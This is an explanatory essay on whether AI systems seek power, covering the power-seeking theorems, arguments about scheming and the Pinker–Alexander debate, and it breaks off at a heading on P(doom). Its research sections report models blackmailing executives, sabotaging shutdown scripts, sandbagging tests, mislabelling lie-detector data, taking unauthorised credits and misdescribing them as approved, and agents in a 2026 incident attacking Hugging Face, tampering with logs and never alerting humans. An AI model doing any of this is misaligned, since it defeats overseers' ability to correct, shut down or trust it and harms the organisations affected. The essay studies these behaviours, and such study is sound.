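Here s is the agent's present state, V(s) is the best total score the agent can get from there on, and R(s) is the score for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before, and the fraction in front keeps long futures from inflating the total. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of Off is 1/2, the average of a single score, and the power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three scores. Power in this sense means having good options left, whatever the agent's goal turns out to be.

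Their larger example is Pac-Man, with its usual rules but without the points. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that never changes. By staying alive, the player can reach thousands of other states. So for most ways of scoring the states, including ones that have nothing to do with eating dots, an agent that maximises its long-run average score should avoid immediate capture.

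The theorem covers only agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. The shutdown result also depends on the agent caring about later steps, because an agent that cares only about its next step would compare Off with the junction and be equally likely to prefer either. The result depends on how the modeller draws the tree, too. If the agent could choose among three kinds of shutdown and cared which one it got, there would be three places on each side and no tendency either way.

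Another limit concerns the premise about missing values. The theorem counts goals but doesn't measure how likely a developer is to choose each one. A developer who wanted a machine that accepts shutdown would give Off the highest score, even though only six of the 24 arrangements do so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but add that this may be hard. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would take power from anyone else. The agent in the tree harms nobody by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they did not prove it.

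### Why Turner warned against using it

Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, expected in 2021 that its main conclusions would apply to systems that developers train in practice. He no longer thinks optimal policies are a good guide to such systems. He told an early critic that the critic had been right about this and that not listening had been a serious error.

His reason is that training a network with reward need not give it the aim of getting reward, or the best possible strategy for getting it. When the network gets a reward, the training algorithm adjusts it so that whatever it just did becomes more likely. This can leave it with habits, rules of thumb or several half-formed aims that happened to earn reward. People who cite the theorem as evidence about a chatbot are confusing a system trained to earn more reward with one that earns the most reward possible.

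A fair reply is that some training algorithms provably reach the optimal policy if they run for long enough, so it is useful to know what that policy would do even if no real system reaches it. Turner still thinks the mathematics may describe an agent that plans internally by scoring possible outcomes, which some future systems might do. He prefers a later paper, written with Prasad Tadepalli, that drops the assumption of optimality. It relies on "retargetability", which means that changing some setting in a decision-maker can redirect it towards many different outcomes. If most of those outcomes require power, then most settings produce power-seeking. That could apply to a trained network, but somebody would have to show that training selects among the settings roughly evenly.

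### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen basic desires and asks which choices become more likely simply because it is rational. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe gets weak support at best.

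These tendencies can be slight. Suppose an agent has three options. Two lead to certain outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two further outcomes. Each of the four outcomes gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two scores, and averages are less likely to be extreme, so it is the best option only 7 times in 24, or about 29%, against about 35% for each of the certain outcomes. An agent with random desires would therefore choose the gamble slightly less often than either certain outcome, but this bias is far too small to predict that it would seize infrastructure such as a power station.

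Gallow and Turner agree that having more choices later is attractive. They differ mainly over what follows from this, and advocates can fairly object that random desires are a strange model of the goals people give machines. An agent that assigned a random score to every possible history of the world would find money no more useful than anything else. But money, time and computers all help with more ordinary goals, such as making a profit, proving a theorem or curing a disease. Convergence therefore depends not only on rationality but also on goals being structured like human projects, as the goals of commercial AI systems probably will be.

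David Thorstad, another philosopher, is more concerned with how strong a claim advocates need. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he sets out five challenges to mathematical results of this type, and he argues more generally that the usual defences of instrumental convergence establish too little. Power could be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it, and most agents could pursue it without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. Nearly everyone could use a million pounds, for example, but few people rob banks to get it. Bostrom's own definition uses the word "implying" to get from the claim that power is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it.

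An advocate would reply that bank robbers have to worry about the police and their own consciences, while a superintelligence with a decisive advantage and no concern for people would not. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends more on the premises that the AI would have that advantage and lack that concern than on instrumental convergence.

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and calls the concept too murky to have made any real predictions. Arepo, a blogger who admits to not being an expert, has a point that phrases like "a wide range of goals" give no number, so a believer can count a power-seeking system as confirmation and a docile one as an exception. But "incoherent" is too strong, because Turner and Gallow both state exactly what they mean. They disagree because they model goals and choices differently. Arepo quotes Gallow's remark that the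 dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair", but the absence of those dangers is not easily identified that way either.

### Does training produce schemers?

The premise about missing values requires training to go wrong in a particular way. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because it has worked out that good behaviour will protect its real goal and let it gain power later. It plans its treacherous turn from the start. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs* that ordinary training methods would have about a 25% chance of producing a schemer when applied to goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

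Part of his case is what he calls a hazy counting argument. An AI that secretly wanted paperclips, staples or almost anything else it could get more of after its release would have a reason to behave well in training. Many more goals therefore lead to good behaviour through scheming than lead to it honestly. If training selects for good behaviour and cannot detect the goal behind it, it may well produce a schemer. Evan Hubinger had made a related argument in 2022, based on simplicity. Giving a network exactly the goals people value might take a lot of detail, whereas a schemer could have any simple long-term goal and work out for itself how to behave in training.

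Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network has fitted its training data and now faces ten new yes-or-no questions. All 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of answers are consistent with the training data, but only one is entirely right. Counting them equally would give the network about a 0.1% chance of a perfect score. Real networks often do very well on new questions, so counting possibilities equally is a bad guide to what training finds. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network contains a separate "goal" part that could be swapped without changing anything else.

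Turner quoted their essay with approval in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. One reply in the discussion that followed was that Hubinger and others had never meant to count functions, that is, complete sets of answers, but something else, such as how many settings of a network's internal numbers would produce each kind of system. Simple patterns tend to correspond to more settings, which helps to explain why networks generalise. This reply answers the parody, but it makes the counting argument depend on whether a schemer is simpler, in the sense that matters to a training algorithm, than a system that does what it appears to do. Nobody has measured that. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have a fairly simple representation of what people want.

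A model could also learn bad goals in a more ordinary way, which doesn't depend on a counting argument. If human reviewers reward answers that look good, a model that hides a mistake can score better than one that admits it. Training then directly reinforces deception, and the model may learn a broader goal of looking successful and carry it into new situations. Because this claim is about what a particular kind of training rewards, researchers can test it and developers can act on it.

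Turner has similar worries. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he denies that there is good evidence that a language model would become an existential threat without anybody directing it towards a large task. But he worries about people wrapping models in software that lets them act repeatedly and then giving them large projects, as well as pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and power collecting in opaque systems and the hands of their owners. A commenter on the essay agreed that bigger networks with "light" training on human feedback probably wouldn't produce a schemer. Much of the companies' training fit that description in 2024, but less of it does now that they train models intensively on long tasks. Pachocki thinks this kind of training can distort a model's good-sounding reasoning.

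### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The best-known recent argument over this was between Steven Pinker, who had dismissed AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport and repeating his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser". Alexander replied with an open letter on 6 October, and Pinker answered with a much longer essay on 23 November.

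Pinker and Alexander disagree first about intelligence. Pinker thinks doomers treat it as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever people up to an omniscient machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs only the everyday sense of intelligence, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and the series will at some point pass human beings. He also cited studies that found a general factor of ability in rats, primates and birds, and noted that the AI models that are best at translating also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

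Alexander has a better record than Pinker on this question. In a 2022 debate, Alexander predicted that larger models would stop failing at simple puzzles, such as adding one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve the trophy puzzle. In 2023 Pinker doubted that ChatGPT would improve exponentially, noting that it could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations.

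Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. Mathematics needs no laboratory, but drug trials and building factories take time however clever the people running them are. Hanania starts from a similar view in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, having already argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. These arguments count against the idea that one system could gain a decisive advantage in days by thinking hard, as Bostrom supposed in 2003, though AI could still surpass people. They are less reassuring about a system that companies have already connected to laboratories, factories and the internet.

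Pinker's second objection is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He had already argued in *Enlightenment Now* that people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto a machine. The usual reply, that power is useful even to a system that does not desire it for its own sake, still applies. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with this passage and observes that 2027, the year Alexander and his co-authors had thought most likely, was about six weeks away. It is fair to criticize the date, but a late arrival would not show that the motive was impossible.

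Pinker's third objection, made in 2018, is that a system able to outwit humanity would not misread its instructions so badly, because intelligence includes grasping what a speaker means and balancing one aim against another. Current models largely support this view. They handle vague requests far better than the literal-minded machines in Bostrom's examples, so the stories about manipulated smiles now seem less plausible. But advocates now worry more about systems that understand their instructions perfectly and have learned to pursue something else, as the AI in *AI 2027* does when it waits until people think alignment is solved.

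Pinker also found it odd that people clever enough to build such a machine would hand it control of the world without testing it. Most engineers would test it, and in most fields that would be enough. But a scheming AI would pass the tests, and a company racing its competitors might not run enough of them. Despite the tone of their letters, Alexander and Pinker agree that the technology is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, as Robbins (2026) notes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Ayn Rand's voice.

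### What remains of the argument

The objections leave a conditional claim standing, and no one has found a flaw in it. Suppose a system plans over long periods, understands that people could switch it off, can try to prevent this, and has a goal that more time and resources would keep helping. If it also gives people little weight, it has a reason to resist correction and will act on that reason once the attempt looks worthwhile.

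How much the argument should worry anyone depends on whether developers build systems like this, which depends heavily on how they train them. A model that only imitates human writing has little reason to take over the world, because it produces what a person would probably have written next, and few people write workable plans for taking over the world and carry them out. A model rewarded for completing an hour-long programming task is somewhat closer to the agent in the argument, especially if the reward depends only on the result. One that learns to run a project for months, with a budget and competitors, is closer still. Companies have good commercial reasons to move in that direction, because an assistant that stops at every obstacle is not very useful.

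## Do real AI systems behave as the argument predicts?

Current AI systems sometimes do what the instrumental-convergence argument predicts. In experiments, some models have blackmailed people to avoid replacement, disabled a shutdown mechanism or taken resources without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company's systems. The cause of such behavior is harder to identify. A system might resist shutdown because staying on helps it achieve whatever goal it is pursuing, because it is continuing a kind of story that appears often in its training data, or because training has taught it to finish tasks regardless of the consequences.

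### Blackmail in a fictional company

In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. Each model had an ordinary business goal, then read emails showing that the company planned to replace it or that the company's new direction conflicted with its goal. In the best-known version, the emails also revealed that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement.

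According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a conflict with their employer's goals was enough to make all 16 models tested leak confidential documents in at least some runs, even when nobody threatened to replace them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%. Differences this large count against the idea that any capable model with a conflicting goal will act against its employer. Anthropic made both Claude models and they faced the same conflict, so a difference in training probably explains the gap between them.

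In a statement reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributed the models' harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. It argued that because the pattern appeared in every major developer's models, it pointed to a risk more fundamental than one company's methods. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use.

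The main alternative explanation is that the models were completing a plot, since the human writing they were trained on includes many thrillers about a guilty secret, a deadline and a machine about to be replaced. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a relevant result from Anthropic's study. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. So it was not simply performing for its testers, and tests may understate what a model would do outside them. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning the belief at random, so whatever made it treat the situation as real may also have made it more willing to blackmail. Nor does the result rule out the plot explanation, because a model playing a character would also write as though the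 story were real.

Anthropic found that adding rules to the prompt reduced blackmail but didn't prevent it. A later investigation, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, removed the goal conflict from simple scenarios and found that models accepted shutdown every time. This counts against a general urge to survive, but not against instrumental convergence, which predicts resistance only where shutdown would interfere with a goal.

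### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a much plainer setting. A model works through a series of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it is told that its next request will trigger a script that shuts it down. It counts as resisting if it still manages to answer later problems. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of its first 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test.

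This experiment has no villain and no secret to exploit, so the thriller explanation is weaker. But the model has two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may not be clear which takes priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in a version of the experiment where it resisted shutdown. They concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it saw as its main goal. When they stated that accepting shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted.

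The same remedy did not work on every model. When Palisade tried an instruction ending "This should take priority over literally any other instruction," resistance mostly fell, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. That instruction is hard to call ambiguous. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than in the user's message. Neither unclear wording nor a wish to survive explains this difference very well.

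The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Schlatter and his co-authors also attribute the resistance to the unfinished task. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but doesn't consider this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. A reply distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task, from the general kind, where training has left it inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The maths experiment fits the narrow kind but can't rule out the general one.

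The narrow kind uses the clip-maker's reasoning from the worked example, applied to a task that ends after a few problems. It is a real instance of the theory but a poor basis for predicting disaster. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims: some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, future ones probably will too, and they will do so when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The experiments support the first claim. The third is much stronger, and most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could reasonably count as evidence against widespread resistance.

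### A warning from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s studies of whether apes could master human language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdote and description, and had no strong theory to test.

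A transcript in which a model reasons its way to blackmail shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use or whether the model would have behaved differently with nothing to gain. Testing whether the incentive mattered requires a control, a second version of the scenario in which only the incentive changes.

The criticism concerns what researchers may infer about a model's motives, and is less reassuring about harm. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent merely playing a character with a survival instinct can still do real damage if it has tools to act with.

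### Experiments with better controls

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built controls into a set of routine office problems. In one, an agent must keep a cloud service running although its team is short of credits. It can scale down the service and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the approval that company policy requires. The researchers wrote seven such tasks, each in eight versions, and ran ten models three times on every version, for 1,680 runs.

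The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Whether the agent had an honest way to succeed mattered most. With the official route open and the shortcut forbidden, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, and neither did adding language about the agent's own existence.

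The comparison closest to the theory involved two versions in which policy allowed the shortcut. The shortcut helped with the task in only one of them, and agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless. So usefulness affects what these systems do, even in a mundane setting. But the agents usually tried the official route first, as they did in 74 of the 83 cases that a later audit supported. When one model, GLM-5.1, was still 500 credits short after scaling down, it took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

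The researchers found no coherent planning against users' interests, though some agents misdescribed what they had done, for instance by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding the agents of the policy cut the number of runs in which they took the shortcut from 13 of 18 to 4. Giving them an approved way to report that the task was blocked worked equally well. The agents' behaviour looks more like that of a badly managed employee than that of a paperclip maximiser. But the tasks were short and had no irreversible consequences, so they gave the agents little reason to plan far ahead.

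Zhang and colleagues tested self-preservation more directly. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision that affects the agent itself. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks, and the scenario makes clear that the report will get it deactivated. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

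The 26.4% is a broad count because it includes agents that protested and then complied. In 70% of these cases, or about 18% of all conversations, the outcome the person needed did not happen. Some of the remaining behaviour also has an innocent explanation. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many employers would want from an agent unsure whether to delete itself. However, in 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, which someone reading only the conversation would have missed.

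The study's most informative scenarios come in pairs that keep the decision the same but change who bears the consequences.

| What the agent has to do | How it can go wrong | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label transcripts used to train a lie detector | Mislabels deceptive ones | 21% when the detector will monitor the agent itself | 7% when it will monitor another agent or a human employee |
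| Take a short knowledge test | Answers wrongly on purpose | 24% when a high score leads to its replacement and deletion | 5% when the score has no such consequence |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Avoids or delays doing it | 54% when the memory holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% when it doesn't |
| Carry out a cost cut | Avoids or delays doing it | 51% when the cut removes the agent | 64% when it removes an ordinary tool |

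The first two pairs are hard to explain as persistence at a task, because the agent does the task worse when the result threatens the agent. In the other two, agents protect people's records and ordinary software at least as readily as themselves. A researcher who saw only the agent resisting a cost cut would probably have mistaken this for self-preservation.

The reasons agents gave fit this mixture. They cited their own fate in 37% of self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a milder restriction, cases citing the agent's own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all conversations, while those citing the task stayed at 12%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no effect from language about the agent's existence, but they were counting shortcuts towards finishing a job, which would not necessarily keep the agent running.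 In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, resisting the decision does keep it running.

Agents resisted most often, in 69% of cases, when a person asked them to give up access or computing power. All 15 models did so at least sometimes. This is what Omohundro's argument would lead us to expect, although an agent with unfinished work also has an ordinary reason to keep its tools.

Results from other 2026 experiments differ on how much the prompt matters. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming to avoid shutdown dropped to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the agent's goal. The DeepMind team noted that businesses almost never write such prompts. But Dawn Song, a computer scientist whose team found models protecting other models from shutdown, told Fortune that her prompts didn't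 contain such language. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another AI agent after positive interactions with it. The paperclip argument doesn't explain why a system would protect another when doing so doesn't help its own task. The system may have learned loyalty from human writing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest real incident so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve that way, which nobody had intended. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

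Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent" and had not meant to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

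The agents organised themselves quickly. One with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them passed parts on to others. They developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a plan and ordering a halt. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Agents near the end of their runs left notes for successors. But one agent invited objections to a risky plan, waited only about 40 seconds, and went ahead when none arrived.

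METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting access to the program that would score their work or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Another motive, mentioned by 66, was a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but they didn't submit them because they thought the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. It would not have done so, and they could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

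Most of the agents recognized that they were doing something they shouldn't. One justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. A few agents set limits, though odd ones. For example, one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent, which was itself using stolen access, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

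METR also found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. Their reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer, and very rarely about hiding from people. This is some evidence against a treacherous turn in which the agents knowingly deceived their overseers, but it is limited because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its readings were too charitable.

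### Seeking power, or refusing to give up?

Some of what the agents did resembles Bostrom's list of convergent means. Agents with hundreds of different exercises ended up seeking the same things: wider internet access, credentials, shared tools and information about whoever was judging them. Some collected access without a clear plan for using it. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem". But every agent was trying to pass the same benchmark, so this is convergence among very similar goals.

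The agents showed almost no self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and decided to proceed. Another had a lot of budget left and hesitated, but wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding that its prospects were already close to zero.

Some of this fits Bostrom's theory. He allowed that an agent with copies elsewhere may not care what happens to any one of them, and an agent that expects to fail loses little by stopping. But the theory doesn't explain why an agent whose only goal was to pass its own exercise would give anything up for the others, since their success added nothing to its score. Either the agents had picked up some wider goal, or they had a habit of co-operating. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained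 to work with other agents in certain cases, which supports the second explanation, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

Over-trained persistence explains more of the episode than a desire for power does. The episode began with impossible exercises, the main model was unusually persistent, and nearly every large project was aimed at the score. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited. But the clip-maker had no desire for power either, and persistence at a benchmark was enough to produce a coordinated attack on a company that had nothing to do with the benchmark. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot.

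Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If a model believed it was attacking a practice target, the attack shows poor judgement at most and is not evidence of a harmful motive. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The scan looked for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

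### What current systems cannot do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, concluded that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in the relevant areas. For instance, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some find loopholes in evaluations. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report describes some experts who consider loss of control implausible and others who think it likely enough to take seriously.

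The report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack. The attack weakens any assumption that agents can't co-ordinate for days without human direction, but it doesn't overturn the report's conclusion. Hugging Face locked the agents out, most of the leading ones had already stopped when their runs ended, and they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. However, OpenAI reports that agents compromised parts of its own infrastructure in the following week.

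Anthropic's more recent *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models is low. It bases this on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes and that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

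The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because models that are safe only because they would fail at anything catastrophic become less safe as they improve, while models that are safe because they have good goals need not become dangerous as they grow more capable.

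### How to tell the explanations apart

If a model is imitating stories, its behaviour should change when the story does. To test this, researchers can keep the incentives fixed and replace the scheming executive with a routine maintenance notice, or keep the drama and remove anything the model could gain. Zhang and colleagues found that describing the consequences more plainly or more dramatically affected how often agents blocked the desired outcome, so presentation matters. It can't explain all of the behaviour, because the use of shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks depended on how useful the shortcuts were, not on talk of existential stakes.

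An agent that puts finishing its task above everything else should stop resisting shutdown once the task is done, or once someone makes clear that stopping counts as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved this way in DeepMind's version of the shutdown experiment, but Grok 4 did not in Palisade's. Such an agent should also sacrifice itself if that gets the task done.

This is hard to separate from the pursuit of power as a means, because an agent that grabs resources to finish a task is already doing that for as long as the task lasts. The useful test is whether the agent gathers access that its present task doesn't need, keeps it after the task is over, does so across unrelated tasks, and would refuse to give it back when asked. The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure are suggestive, but their exercises were unfinished, so nobody knows what they would have done next.

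Nearly all these experiments also use goals that researchers wrote into the prompt. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns ordinary software tasks into shutdown tests, has this limit and suggests testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals. An agent with a goal of its own might resist more strongly than one given a goal in its prompt. It might also act earlier, by persuading its operator never to request a shutdown, and the test would then record it as fully compliant.

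The best evidence about real incidents would come from the models' training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the involved models in similar situations, search the training data for similar earlier incidents, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour goes away. Nobody has done this for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model afterwards, and METR's investigators could not question it.

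## What does a P(doom) number mean, and how is one worked out?

P(doom) is the usual name for an estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. People have to arrive at this probability by judgement, because no experiment on current models yields one.

P(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something and isn't calculated by counting past cases. Someone whose P(doom) is 10% is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. A single outcome can't prove the number right or wrong, since survival is compatible with both 10% and 90%. Forecasters normally check many predictions together, because the things a good forecaster calls 10% likely should happen about one time in ten. Nobody can run that check on human extinction, and people disagree about whether the number is worth stating.

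### Four choices behind the number

Two people who both say "20%" may have very different beliefs. They may count different outcomes as doom, or have different dates in mind. One may also assume that someone builds superintelligence, or that governments and companies carry on as they are, while the other does not.

Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The definition can greatly change even one person's estimate. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote the post *My views on "doom"* in April 2023 because people kept asking him for a single number. He gave several, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows in a diagram, and he defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

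| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% in an AI takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

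The three parts of the 46% in *Graphical Representations* don't overlap, so they can be added, but the rows of the table overlap heavily. A journalist could honestly report Christiano's P(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is a probability of extinction, because by "most people" he meant more than half. On his figures, about half of AI takeovers leave most people alive, and he thought AI systems might care about humans a little. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% another.

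The deadline matters because risk accumulates over time. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to a little under 10% over ten years and about 36% between now and 2070. Some estimates have a fixed end date, but many have none. Christiano counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so his figures for the decade after it are not tied to particular calendar years.

Many statements about doom are also conditional. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it before making alignment more robust, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That sounds far more pessimistic than 22%, but it leaves open how likely people are to build superintelligence that way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence this century and a 60% chance of doom if it comes.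 Ignoring other routes to doom, their overall P(doom) is 30%, but a listener who hears only "60%" will think it is twice that.

Christiano's 2023 figures allow for the efforts people will make to avoid disaster. In the discussion under his post, he said he would raise the 15% chance of a takeover by human-built AI to about 50% if nobody made any such effort. He wasn't sure that "no effort" was a coherent assumption, since it is hard to separate regulation from the precautions a company takes to make a good product. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. If he is right, a P(doom) that allows for this response could stay low even as the underlying risk rises.

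### How a figure changes as people repeat it

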